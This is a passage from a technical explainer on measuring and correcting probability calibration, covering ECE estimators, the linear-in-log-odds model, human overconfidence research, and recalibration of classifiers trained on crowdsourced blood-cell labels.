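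Kernel methods replace bins with weighted averages. To estimate the true frequency at a stated probability of 70%, they average the outcomes of all cases and give the most weight to those closest to 70%. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) draws a smoothed reliability diagram this way, using a bell-shaped weighting that folds back at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. The diagram no longer jumps at arbitrary bin boundaries, but someone still has to choose the width of the weighting, called the bandwidth, or a rule for setting it. If the bandwidth is too wide, real errors are averaged away, and if it is too narrow, the curve follows chance variation in the outcomes. In the simulations of Roelofs and colleagues, one kernel estimator had the least bias of any method for perfectly calibrated networks and by far the most for realistic ones.

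Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, needs neither bins nor a bandwidth. It sorts the cases by stated probability, subtracts each probability from its outcome (1 or 0) to get an error, multiplies each error by the next one in the list, and averages the products. If two adjacent cases both have a stated probability of 0.70 and the true frequency is also 0.70, each error averages zero, and so does their product, because the outcomes are independent. If the true frequency is 0.92, each error averages 0.22 and the product averages 0.22², the square of the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency. Chance errors cancel because the method never multiplies a case's error by itself.

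On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and it approaches that error as the sample grows. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. RankECE came closer than binned estimates did to a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews. Using ten bins worked well for two models and inconsistently for the other two. Increasing the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size still left a noticeable bias for two models.

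RankECE has low bias but can be imprecise in small samples. For 100 perfectly calibrated probabilities spread evenly over the scale, its standard deviation is about 0.018 by Chatterjee and Barber's formula, almost two-thirds of the reliability in the worked example. RankECE compares each case only with its neighbours, while a binned estimate with 20 cases per bin uses every pair within each bin. A debiased estimate with a few bins may therefore be better for a single person's 100 judgments.

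Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, replace the bins with a fitted recalibration function, which predicts the true frequency from the stated probability. They divide the test cases into five parts, fit the function on four and apply it to the fifth, repeating this so that each part is held out once. They then estimate the absolute calibration error by averaging a contribution from each case, which depends only on the direction of the correction. If the function raises a stated probability p, the case contributes its outcome minus p. If the function lowers it, the case contributes p minus the outcome.

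Suppose cells with a stated probability of 0.70 have a true frequency of 0.92. If the function raises 0.70 to any higher value, each blast contributes 0.30 and each non-blast −0.70, and the average is

0.92 × 0.30 − 0.08 × 0.70 = 0.22

which is exactly the gap. If the function lowers 0.70 by mistake, the average is −0.22. A bad function can therefore reduce the expected estimate but cannot inflate it. Chance does not inflate it either, because the outcomes that determine the direction are separate from the outcomes that enter the average. V-ECE is thus a lower bound on the true error in expectation, although a particular sample can still give a value that is too high.

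Berta and colleagues tested estimators of calibration error on the predictions of 176 two-class classifiers. They used a separate model to learn a plausible true frequency for each stated probability, then drew new outcomes from those frequencies, so they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit their bins or curves to the same cases they score overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of the samples. Versions of V-ECE overestimated it in 13% to 34%.

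V-ECE is still biased downward, with a median estimate of 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error. Squared error is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of each correction as well as its direction. With two classes, V-ECE was not clearly more accurate than binning. On the absolute error, its default version was statistically tied with an ordinary ECE that used 15 equal-mass bins, and methods that fit and score the same cases were better at ranking the eight classifiers trained on each dataset. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of the five estimators tested. The smallest test set had 915 cases, so these results do not show how V-ECE would perform on one person's 100 judgments.

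*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which is easier to estimate than ECE. For every possible interval of stated probabilities, it adds up the signed errors within the interval and divides by the total number of cases. The cutoff calibration error is the largest absolute result. Its sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, without assumptions about how the true frequency varies. Its values are not comparable with ECE. In the worked example it is 0.075, half the ECE, because the probabilities are too high in the lower half of the scale and too low in the upper half, so the errors offset each other in any interval that spans both.

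### Bounds, intervals and tests

Every estimator of the true calibration error needs some assumption about how the true frequency varies with the stated probability. If the true frequency could be 60% at a stated probability of 70.00% and 90% at 70.01%, no finite sample would contain enough cases at each value to reveal the difference. Chatterjee and Barber show formally that, for any estimator of the squared calibration error, there are situations in which its average result is wrong by a fixed amount, however many cases it uses.

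*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on the absolute calibration error that hold with a chosen probability for a finite sample. The first of its two methods requires a limit on how much the true frequency rises and falls in total across the range of stated probabilities. That total is at most 1 if the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. The second method adds a small random change to each output, which smooths out any sudden jumps in the true frequency. The limit then applies to the altered classifier, but the change hardly affected performance in the paper's experiments. A developer can use an upper limit like these to show that a model's error is small, but someone trying to show that the model has any error at all would use a lower bound such as V-ECE's.

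A confidence interval gives a range for the error. The usual way to make one is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed cases and measures how much the estimate varies. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small. The estimate behaves differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models, so they constructed an interval for the squared error that allows for both cases. For the absolute error, *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) traces the difficulty to the absolute value's sharp corner at zero, where a calibrated model's error lies.

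If the interval of Sun and colleagues includes zero, the test data cannot distinguish the model from a calibrated one. When the test set is small, this is weak evidence of good calibration, because the interval for a badly calibrated model could also include zero.

Kull and colleagues' simulation for CIFAR-10 is a more direct test for miscalibration. It drew labels from the network's own probabilities, so it shows what ECE to expect if the network were perfectly calibrated. This method works with any estimator, including those without bins. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) builds on it.

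### Reading a reported ECE

A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance when measured on 1,000 cases in ten evenly filled bins. With 10,000 cases, an ECE of 0.03 is three times the chance level. The sample size and the number of bins are therefore as important as the ECE itself. In a study of people, the relevant sample size is the number of judgments behind each score, not the total across participants.

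A reader should also check which version of ECE the paper reports, whether the bins have equal widths or equal numbers of cases, and whether the conclusion holds under a different choice. If one model has a lower ECE than another with 10 bins but a higher ECE with 15, the data do not show which is better calibrated.

A confidence interval helps if its method works when the true calibration error is near zero, as it is for a well-calibrated model. The ordinary bootstrap is unreliable in that case. The most useful number to report alongside an ECE is the ECE expected under perfect calibration. If a paper omits it, 0.32 × √(K/N), for K bins and N examples, is a rough estimate when the probabilities are evenly spread. The value is usually lower for a classifier whose outputs are mostly near 0% and 100%. Anyone who has the stated probabilities can get a more accurate estimate by simulating outcomes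 from them, without knowing the true outcomes.

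## How do under-extreme and over-extreme probabilities differ?

Probabilities are under-extreme, or too cautious, if they lie closer to 50% than the observed frequencies do, and over-extreme, or too certain, if they lie closer to 0% or 100%. Both can produce the same ECE, but a reader should adjust a stated 70% upward if the source is under-extreme and downward if it is over-extreme.

The network in the worked example of 100 cells was under-extreme. A judge who gives half of the cells a 10% probability of being blasts and the other half 90% is over-extreme if blasts make up 25% of the first half and 75% of the second. That judge classifies 75% of the cells correctly.

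| | Cautious network | Over-extreme judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Blasts among cells at 90% | 100% | 75% |

These errors lead to opposite mistakes. A doctor who intervenes above 20% and accepts the network's probabilities at face value will intervene on cells given a 30% probability, although only 8% of them are blasts. A doctor who uses the judge's probabilities the same way will ignore cells given 10%, although 25% of them are blasts. With a cutoff of 80%, the mistakes are reversed. The doctor using the network ignores cells given 70%, although 92% of them are blasts, and the doctor using the judge intervenes on cells given 90%, although only 75% of them are.

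### What the diagrams show

On a reliability diagram, under-extreme probabilities produce a curve steeper than the diagonal. The curve is below the diagonal on the left, where events happen less often than stated, and above it on the right. Over-extreme probabilities produce a flatter curve, which is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. If the diagram plots accuracy against confidence instead, the curve is above the diagonal for under-extreme probabilities and below it for over-extreme ones.

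A histogram of the stated probabilities is easy to misread. Under-extreme probabilities tend to cluster in the middle and over-extreme ones at the ends, but the probabilities of an accurate, well-calibrated model cluster at the ends too. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, almost half of the novices' answers were at most 10% or at least 90% before they saw any of the network's output. After the researchers recalibrated the network, more than 80% of its probabilities were in those ranges. Only the novices were over-extreme, because the network's higher accuracy justified its more frequent use of extreme probabilities.

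### The linear-in-log-odds model

The linear-in-log-odds (LLO) model describes a calibration curve with two numbers. If p is the stated probability and q is the frequency with which the event happens, then

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The stated probabilities are under-extreme if the slope α is above 1, because the true log-odds are further from zero than the stated ones, and over-extreme if α is below 1. The intercept β measures a general tilt toward one class. Perfect calibration requires α = 1 and β = 0.

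The model is easier to work with in odds. When β is 0, the true odds are the stated odds raised to the power α. A stated 70% is odds of 7 to 3, so if α is 2, the true odds are 49 to 9, or about 84%. When the over-extreme judge states 90%, the stated odds are 9 to 1 but the true odds are 3 to 1. Since 3 is the square root of 9, the judge's slope, α, is exactly 0.5. The slope that best fits the cautious network is about 2.9.

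| Stated probability | True frequency if α = 0.29 | α = 0.55 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 56% | 61% | 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 65% | 77% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 79% | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |

In the blood-cell experiment, the novices who were shown the network's original, cautious probabilities had an average slope of 0.29 before seeing them and 0.55 afterward. A slope of 0.29 is severe miscalibration. When these novices answered 90%, the cell was a blast only about 65% of the time.

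A stated 50% has log-odds of zero, so β is the event's true log-odds at that stated probability. A positive β means the event then happens more than half the time, and a negative β means less than half. The laboratory in which only one cell in ten is a blast has pure tilt, with a slope of 1 and a β of about −2.2. The novices had very little tilt. At the start, the three groups' average β was between 0.07 and 0.13, so 52% or 53% of the cells they put at 50% were blasts.

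Naming the other class as the event leaves the slope α unchanged and reverses the sign of the intercept β. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), which writes the slope as γ and the intercept as log δ, gives the corrected probability of the non-event as 1 minus the corrected probability of the event. It warns against putting the non-event's stated probability through the same formula. In the laboratory, a stated blast probability of 80% is corrected to 31%, so the corrected probability of non-blast is 69%. Putting the stated 20% for non-blast through the blast formula would give 3% instead.

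If a source is both tilted and too extreme, the calibration curve crosses the diagonal away from 50%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.55, it crosses at 75%. Every stated probability below 75% is then too low, and every one above it is too high.

Researchers estimate α and β by logistic regression, with the true class as the outcome and the log-odds of the stated probability as the predictor. This needs no bins and uses all of a person's answers to estimate two numbers, which helps when there are only 100 answers. Assuming a shape for the calibration curve to make up for limited data is an old idea. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes how Shuford and Brown fitted straight lines to people's calibration curves, on the ordinary probability scale, and reported fairly stable results from tests of only 15 or 20 questions.

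The true curve may have a different shape from the LLO curve. An LLO curve can cross the diagonal only once between 0% and 100%, so it cannot represent errors that change direction more than once. Answers of 0% or 100% are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits the same equation to prices in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It leaves out prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents because tiny price changes there would dominate the log-odds. A move from 98 to 99 cents changes the log-odds by 0.70, compared with 0.04 for a move from 50 to 51 cents.

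Some sources have no useful slope. The classifier that always outputs 50% has stated log-odds of zero, so any slope α fits equally well. The best-fitting slope is infinite for the classifier that outputs 55% for every blast and 45% for every non-blast. A slope of zero means that the event is equally frequent at every stated probability, and a negative slope means that it becomes rarer as the stated probability rises.

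With more than two classes, *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) uses one class as a baseline and divides each other class's probability by the baseline's. It then adjusts the logarithm of each ratio with its own slope and intercept. Temperature scaling is the special case in which all the slopes are equal and all the intercepts are zero.

### Overconfidence, and slopes that mean something else

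Psychologists write more often about overconfidence than over-extremity. *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) measures overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a negative value means underconfidence. If β is 0, an over-extreme source is overconfident and an under-extreme one is underconfident. With a tilt, this may not hold. In the earlier example of 200 cells, the network's average confidence equalled its accuracy, so by this measure it was neither overconfident nor underconfident. Its LLO slope is about 1.1 and its β is about −0.67, so almost all of its error is tilt.

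*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three meanings of "overconfidence". They are overestimation of one's own performance, overplacement of oneself relative to others, and overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Average confidence minus accuracy comes closest to overestimation and does not measure overplacement, since a positive value means that a person expects more correct answers than they get.

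Other fields use the slope but describe its values differently. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* uses "overconfidence" for market prices with a slope below 1. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) treats a slope below 1 as a sign of overfitting and one above 1 as a sign of underfitting, terms that name a suspected cause rather than the pattern.

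A more serious problem is that the slope does not always relate the same two quantities. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants an AI's confidence in its answer and asked them whether the answer was correct. The slope in their LLO model multiplies the log-odds of the AI's stated confidence to give the accuracy that the participant attributes to the AI, not its actual accuracy. The average slope at the start was 0.69, which means that participants treated differences in the AI's confidence as smaller than they appeared. It doesn't mean that the participants or the AI were over-extreme.

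Whether they were right to do so depends on the AI's own slope, which was far above 1. Li and Steyvers drew its confidence from two bell-shaped distributions on the log-odds scale, centred on 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the answers were correct. These numbers imply a slope of 8, so when the AI's confidence was 60% before rounding, it was right about 96% of the time. In another condition, they made the AI "overconfident" by moving both distributions up by 1, which changed the intercept from 0 to −8 but left the slope at 8. The overconfident AI was therefore tilted toward claiming to be correct, but in the blood-cell study's terms it was still heavily under-extreme.

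A model can also predict the stated probability from the true one, in which case over-extreme judgments have a slope above 1. If the relation is exact and there is no tilt, a slope of 0.29 in one convention corresponds to about 3.4 in the other. Comparing slopes from two papers therefore requires checking which probability each model predicts.

### Why an accurate, calibrated model must be very certain

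Suppose a two-class model is calibrated, and let w be the share of cases to which it assigns a confidence of c. Of those cases, it classifies a share c correctly. Its overall accuracy is the sum of these shares over all the confidence levels it uses:

accuracy = Σ w × c = average confidence

A calibrated model that is 94% accurate has an average confidence of 94%, so it can have 50% confidence in at most 12% of cases and must have more than 90% confidence in at least 40% of them. These limits tighten as accuracy rises. A perfectly accurate and calibrated model can only output 0% and 100%, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out that this would be equivalent to telling people the right answer.

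Calibrated models with the same accuracy have the same average confidence, but they can distribute it differently over the cases. One model might assign 94% to its predicted class every time, while another assigns 100% in 88% of cases and 50% in the other 12%. If calibrated, both are 94% accurate, but the second model's probabilities show which cases are doubtful, and its Brier score is 0.030, compared with 0.056 for the first.

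Comparing a model's average confidence with its accuracy is a quick test for miscalibration, though a miscalibrated model can pass if overconfidence in some predictions offsets underconfidence in others. A model with 94% accuracy and 80% average confidence is underconfident on average.

### Are people over-extreme?

The same arithmetic applies to people, and most participants in calibration experiments are overconfident. In typical results from earlier research, reported by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), answers with a stated probability of 70% were right about 60% of the time, and answers at 90% were right only about 75% of the time. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* gives the same figure for 90% and adds that it holds for questions of moderate difficulty.

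Both figures imply an LLO slope of about 0.5, the same as the over-extreme judge's, so that judge is close to a typical participant. The model fits answers of 100% less well. Koriat and colleagues report that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they claimed to be absolutely certain, but on a curve with a slope of 0.5, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a stated probability of 94%.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* describes over-extremity as the most common form of human miscalibration, citing a 2004 review by Dale Griffin and Lyle Brenner. The novices in its study were an extreme case, with an average slope of about 0.28 before they saw the network's output. Individuals varied widely, with some spreading their answers almost evenly over the scale and others keeping to a few numbers that expressed high certainty.

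Most of the older evidence comes from questions with two possible answers, where people choose one and then state a probability between 50% and 100% that they are right. These questions cannot reveal a tilt toward a named class, because people don't state a probability for one. Other studies, including the blood-cell experiment, used the full scale from 0% to 100%. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips found that the full-scale curves from laboratory studies were roughly symmetric, which corresponds to a β near zero, while most of the curves for weather forecasters had a constant bias. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that forecasters may prefer predicting rain that doesn't come to missing rain that does, whereas people answering quiz questions have no reason to favour one kind of error.

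People's probabilities are not always over-extreme. Lichtenstein and colleagues judged weather forecasters to be quite well calibrated, and noted that forecasters usually had several years of practice in stating probabilities. They were more puzzled by 150 Israeli students who estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. The students had no training in probability or foreign affairs, but their calibration curve was remarkably close to the diagonal, apart from answers of 0% and 100% and a dip at 70%.

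People can also become too cautious. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people, to 12 untrained participants and eight experts. The experts, who included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves, all knew the research on overconfidence. The untrained participants were right 68% of the time, with an average confidence of 74%. They said they were certain of 22% of their answers, and 15% of those were wrong. The experts were right 75% of the time, with an average confidence of 68%. All eight were underconfident, apparently because they had tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

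Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also scored both groups by the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The untrained group scored 0.0118 and the experts 0.0100, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the two groups had erred in opposite directions.

### The effect of difficulty

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues summarize, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were closely correlated, at 0.91, so people were more confident when the questions were easier, but they didn't adjust their confidence enough.

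On the hardest tasks, participants' confidence showed no sign of calibration. They looked at children's drawings and guessed whether the artist was European or Asian, or studied stock-market charts and predicted whether each stock would rise. They were right 53% of the time about the drawings and 47% about the stocks. A little knowledge helped in a similar task with handwriting samples. People who had first studied ten correctly labelled examples were right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had studied the same examples without labels, and they were much better calibrated.

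Some of these comparisons sorted questions by how many people had answered them correctly, which can make easy questions appear to show underconfidence when there is none. A question that attracts many lucky guesses counts as easy, and the luck raises its accuracy without raising anyone's confidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff avoided this problem in their study of experts by measuring difficulty from the facts. Each question compared two populations, distances or lengths of time. They divided the larger by the smaller and counted the half of the questions with the largest ratios as easy. Participants got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones. The effect was still strong, and ten of the 12 untrained participants were underconfident on the easy half even though the untrained group was overconfident on the whole test.

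They then measured how much each person's confidence changed with difficulty. They divided the rise in average confidence from the hard questions to the easy ones by the rise in accuracy, so a perfect adjustment scores 1. The untrained participants averaged 0.37 and the experts 0.60. A third group of 15 people, who had earlier practised with feedback on their calibration, averaged 0.30. Their training had reduced overconfidence without making them more sensitive to difficulty.

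Each group therefore has a level of difficulty at which its average confidence equals its accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated this level at about 78% correct for the untrained participants, close to an earlier estimate of 80%, and at 63% for the trained group and 58% for the experts. They concluded that any comparison of calibration between groups must take difficulty into account. The trained group had the best calibration score of the three, but this may only be because its test happened to be the right difficulty.

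The LLO slope has the same limitation, because how extreme a judge's answers are depends on the task as well as the judge. Suppose the judge who answers only 10% and 90% moves from a task with 75% accuracy to easier ones without changing those answers. At 90% accuracy, the slope is 1 and the judge is perfectly calibrated. At 97%, the slope is about 1.6 and the same answers are not extreme enough.

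Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that people adjust so little because they judge a question's difficulty only by how sure they feel, and that feeling has already shaped the probability they state. In *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments*, Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2012) distinguish an intuitive impression of how strongly the evidence in a case points to an event from a more deliberate assessment of the class of cases, including how common the event is and how informative such evidence tends to be. If people rely mostly on the impression, they will give a high probability to a cell that looks like a blast, even when appearance is a poor guide.

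The novices in the blood-cell experiment began with an accuracy of about 70%, below the crossover of 78%, so we would expect some overconfidence from the older research, but not a slope as low as 0.28. Random variation in their answers may explain part of the difference, because it lowers the slope on its own. Suppose the evidence supports a 70% probability that each cell in a set is a blast, but a person types 50% for half of them and 90% for the rest, at random. Blasts make up 70% of both halves, so the slope is zero, although the person's average answer is exactly right. A low slope can therefore come from this kind of noise as well as from real conviction.

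## Why are some classifiers too cautious and others too certain?

Developers train a classifier to fit its probabilities to a set of labelled examples, usually by minimizing log-loss. The labels normally name a class without any degree of doubt, so the ideal output for a training image of a blast is 100%. Once a network classifies all of its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its logits larger, which changes none of its answers.

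Suppose a network has a confidence of 90% for every image, and correctly classifies all of its training images and 90% of new ones. Further training doubles its logits, which raises its confidence to 98.8%.

| | Confidence 90% | Confidence 98.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss on training images (all correct) | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| Log-loss on new images (90% correct) | 0.325 | 0.452 |

The training loss has fallen by almost 90%, but the network is no more accurate than before. Its probabilities for new images used to be calibrated but are now too extreme, with a linear-in-log-odds (LLO) slope of 0.5.

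Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a real network in 2017. As training continued, the network began to overfit to the log-loss, and its probabilities became concentrated on a single class. They also found that on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the small early network LeNet was inaccurate but fairly well calibrated, while the newer and much larger ResNet was more accurate but overconfident. According to *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020), researchers had come to cite overfitting to the log-loss as the main reason for miscalibration.

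Large networks are not always overconfident, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer image classifiers were underconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still warns that modern networks can become overconfident, including transformers, the design behind most language models. But it relies on the 2017 study, which did not test transformers.

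### Language models and human preferences

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its initial training minimizes log-loss on a large body of text, which rewards probabilities that match how often each word follows the preceding text. Developers then usually have raters compare pairs of answers and train the model further to produce the kind they prefer, which is a different goal from matching those frequencies.

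In a common version of this training, the model maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from its original probabilities. With two possible answers, A and B, the best solution is

new log-odds of A = old log-odds of A + (r_A − r_B) / λ

where r_A and r_B are the rewards. If the rewards come from the standard model of paired comparisons, r_A − r_B is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 70%, answers like A are correct 70% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer A. The new probability is 84% if λ is 1 and 93% if λ is 0.5. With no penalty it goes to 100%, because always giving the preferred answer earns the most reward. The answer is still correct only 70% of the time. This calculation shows why preference training can make a calibrated model over-extreme, but the size of the effect in a real model depends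 on the rewards and the penalty.

A language model can also state its confidence in the text of its answer, for example "I am 90% sure". That number may differ from the probability the model assigns to the answer. If raters favour confident answers, preference training will raise the stated confidence whether or not accuracy improves. Using a proper scoring rule to reward the model for its stated confidence would remove that incentive.

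### How training can make outputs too cautious

Label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence, replaces the training targets of 100% and 0% with less extreme ones. With two classes and 10% smoothing, the targets are 95% and 5%. If a fraction q of the cells in a group are blasts, the average target for the group is 0.9q + 0.05, and the loss is lowest when the network outputs that number. A group made up entirely of blasts gets 95%, and a group that is 90% blasts gets 86%. Unless something else pushes the network toward certainty, its probabilities will be too close to 50%.

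Excess caution and excess certainty can offset each other. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that models trained with label smoothing had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) before any recalibration, but it recommends training without label smoothing and recalibrating afterward.

Mixing training examples has a similar effect. The developer might blend 70% of a blast image with 30% of a non-blast image and set the target probability of a blast to 70%. The network learns to give intermediate probabilities for blended images, and may then be too cautious on ordinary ones.

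Regularization penalizes large weights, which tends to keep the logits small. In a simplified example where every cell in a group is a blast, the log-loss keeps falling as the cells' logit, z, grows. Adding a penalty of 0.025z² makes the total lowest at a logit of about 2.1, so the network outputs 89% for cells that are certain to be blasts.

Soft labels are training targets that express the doubt of human annotators. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) trained networks on satellite images of cities, using the distribution of ten experts' votes on each image as its label. This almost halved expected calibration error (ECE) in most experiments when no other calibration method was used, and reduced the loss on new images by about 10% on average. Label smoothing and temperature scaling performed about as well but needed extra data for tuning.

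Soft labels may not help, because they record the annotators' uncertainty, which can be wrong for the network. *Learning with Confidence* (2024) points out that annotators are often miscalibrated, and models their probabilities as too high, too low, too extreme or not extreme enough. Even well-calibrated annotators can be too uncertain for a network that is more accurate than they are. If they classify 70% of a certain kind of cell correctly and the network classifies 95% correctly, the network would be too cautious if it reproduced their 70% confidence.

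### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

Suppose half of the cells are blasts, and three judges each give every cell either an 80% or a 20% chance of being a blast. Each judge is calibrated and right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent among cells of the same type, so one judge's error doesn't make another's more likely.

| Judges stating 80% | Average probability | Share of cells | Observed frequency of blasts |
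|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 26% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 24% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| 0 | 20% | 26% | 1.5% |

The average is too close to 50% in every row. Three judges who agree are much stronger evidence than one, because each multiplies the odds of blast by four, giving 64 to 1. But the average of three 80s is still 80. Accuracy rises from 80% for a single judge to about 90% for the average, while mean confidence falls from 80% to 70%.

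The effect depends on the judges having different information. If all three relied on the same feature of the cell and always gave the same forecast, the average would equal that forecast and stay calibrated. The same reasoning applies to averaging several networks. If the individual networks' probabilities are too extreme, averaging them may improve calibration.

When an event is rare, averaging judges' probabilities pulls them toward the event's overall frequency rather than toward 50%. If one cell in five is a blast, the same evidence justifies each judge in stating either 50% or 6%. When all three judges state 50%, the cell is a blast 94% of the time, but their average is 50%. When two state 50% and one states 6%, the cell is a blast 50% of the time, but their average is 35%.

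### Training cell classifiers on human probabilities

The network in the blood-cell experiment came from a research programme that trains classifiers on probabilities stated by people. In an early study, *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2023) asked 400 online workers to label images of cells. Half of the workers chose a class and half stated a probability. In both groups, individuals were right 66.3% of the time on average. Combining the choices gave the right label for 82.9% of the images, while averaging the probabilities gave the right label for 88.2%, because an unsure worker has less influence on an average. Networks trained on the probability-based labels were also more accurate and better calibrated.

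The next step was to correct people's miscalibration before averaging. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, recruited users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by annotating medical images. In the condition that asked for probabilities, 78 people took part, and the procedure was as follows:

1. Mix images of known type with the images to be labelled, and give feedback only on the known ones.
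2. Fit an LLO curve to each person's answers on the known images, of which there were 111 per person on average.
3. Use that curve to correct the person's answers on the other images.
4. Average the corrected answers for each image, about 52 of them when all were used.
5. Label the image "blast" if the average is above 50% and "non-blast" if it is below, and train a network on these labels.

Correcting the answers did not make individuals more accurate (68.7% before and 68.2% after), but it raised the accuracy of the crowd's labels from 88.3% to 96.7%. Networks trained on the corrected labels classified 96.0% of unseen images correctly, compared with 89.2% for networks trained on the uncorrected labels.

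Epping and colleagues explain that the correction acts as a set of weights, moving the answers of people whose certainty is unjustified toward 50% so that they count for less in the average. The correction also removed a bias that most participants shared, which averaging alone cannot do. They tended to overestimate the probability of blast, perhaps because many had medical training and thought it worse to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. Before the correction, the labels were right for every blast but only 76.7% of non-blasts. After it, they were right for 99.3% of blasts and 94.0% of non-blasts.

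In a parallel experiment with 360 novices, the gain was smaller, from 81.6% to 85.1%. When a novice answered 0%, the cell was a blast 28% of the time, and when a novice answered 100%, it was a blast only 68% of the time. Correcting these answers well enough to improve the labels took very little data. The crowd was 82.6% accurate with two known images per person, 84.8% with six, and 85.2% with ten.

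Thresholding the averages at 50% discards the crowd's remaining uncertainty. A companion paper, *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, preserved that uncertainty by training networks on the recalibrated probabilities as soft labels. These networks were more accurate and agreed more closely with expert judgments. The paper also found a trade-off between a network's calibration and its alignment with human uncertainty.

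The network that Hegeman and colleagues showed to novices is an example of this trade-off. Its labels had been recalibrated for each person, averaged, and recalibrated again as a group. It was the most accurate network in the companion study, at about 94%, but its probabilities were much too cautious. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* attributes this caution to the human-like level of certainty the network had learned, which did not match its own accuracy. Averaging alone is a less likely cause, because the second recalibration should have corrected most of its effect.

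Training may also have contributed to the calibration error. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 DiagnosUs users in which only 20% of the unlabelled cells were blasts. They compared four kinds of labels, each combining nine people's answers, and trained networks on each kind. Every kind of network had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the labels it was trained on.

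That experiment also tested the effect of averaging directly. Labels made by recalibrating each person's answers and then averaging them were the worst calibrated of the four kinds. When the images used for feedback were also 20% blasts, about 75% of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. These labels missed about 55% of the blasts. Recalibrating the averages as well produced the best-calibrated labels and reduced the misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The networks trained on these labels also had by far the lowest ECE.

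### Three ways to recalibrate a classifier

Recalibrating a trained classifier requires cases with known outcomes that it was not trained on. A network may be right about almost all of its training images, which would make even extreme confidence look justified.

**Platt scaling**, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for support vector machines, fits a logistic regression to the classifier's scores. The developer computes the raw score z for each held-out case and finds the numbers a and b that give the lowest log-loss in

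ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × z + b

where q is the corrected probability. The same a and b then convert the score of every new case. If z is a logit, this is the LLO model, with a as the slope and b as the intercept. Platt also suggested softening the targets to guard against overfitting. With 50 positive cases, the target for each is 51/52, or about 98%, instead of 100%.

**Temperature scaling** is the same correction without the intercept. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, so the slope is 1/T. A temperature of 2 turns 90% into 75%, and a temperature of 0.5 turns it into 98.8%. With more than two classes, a T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly, and a T below 1 spreads them less evenly.

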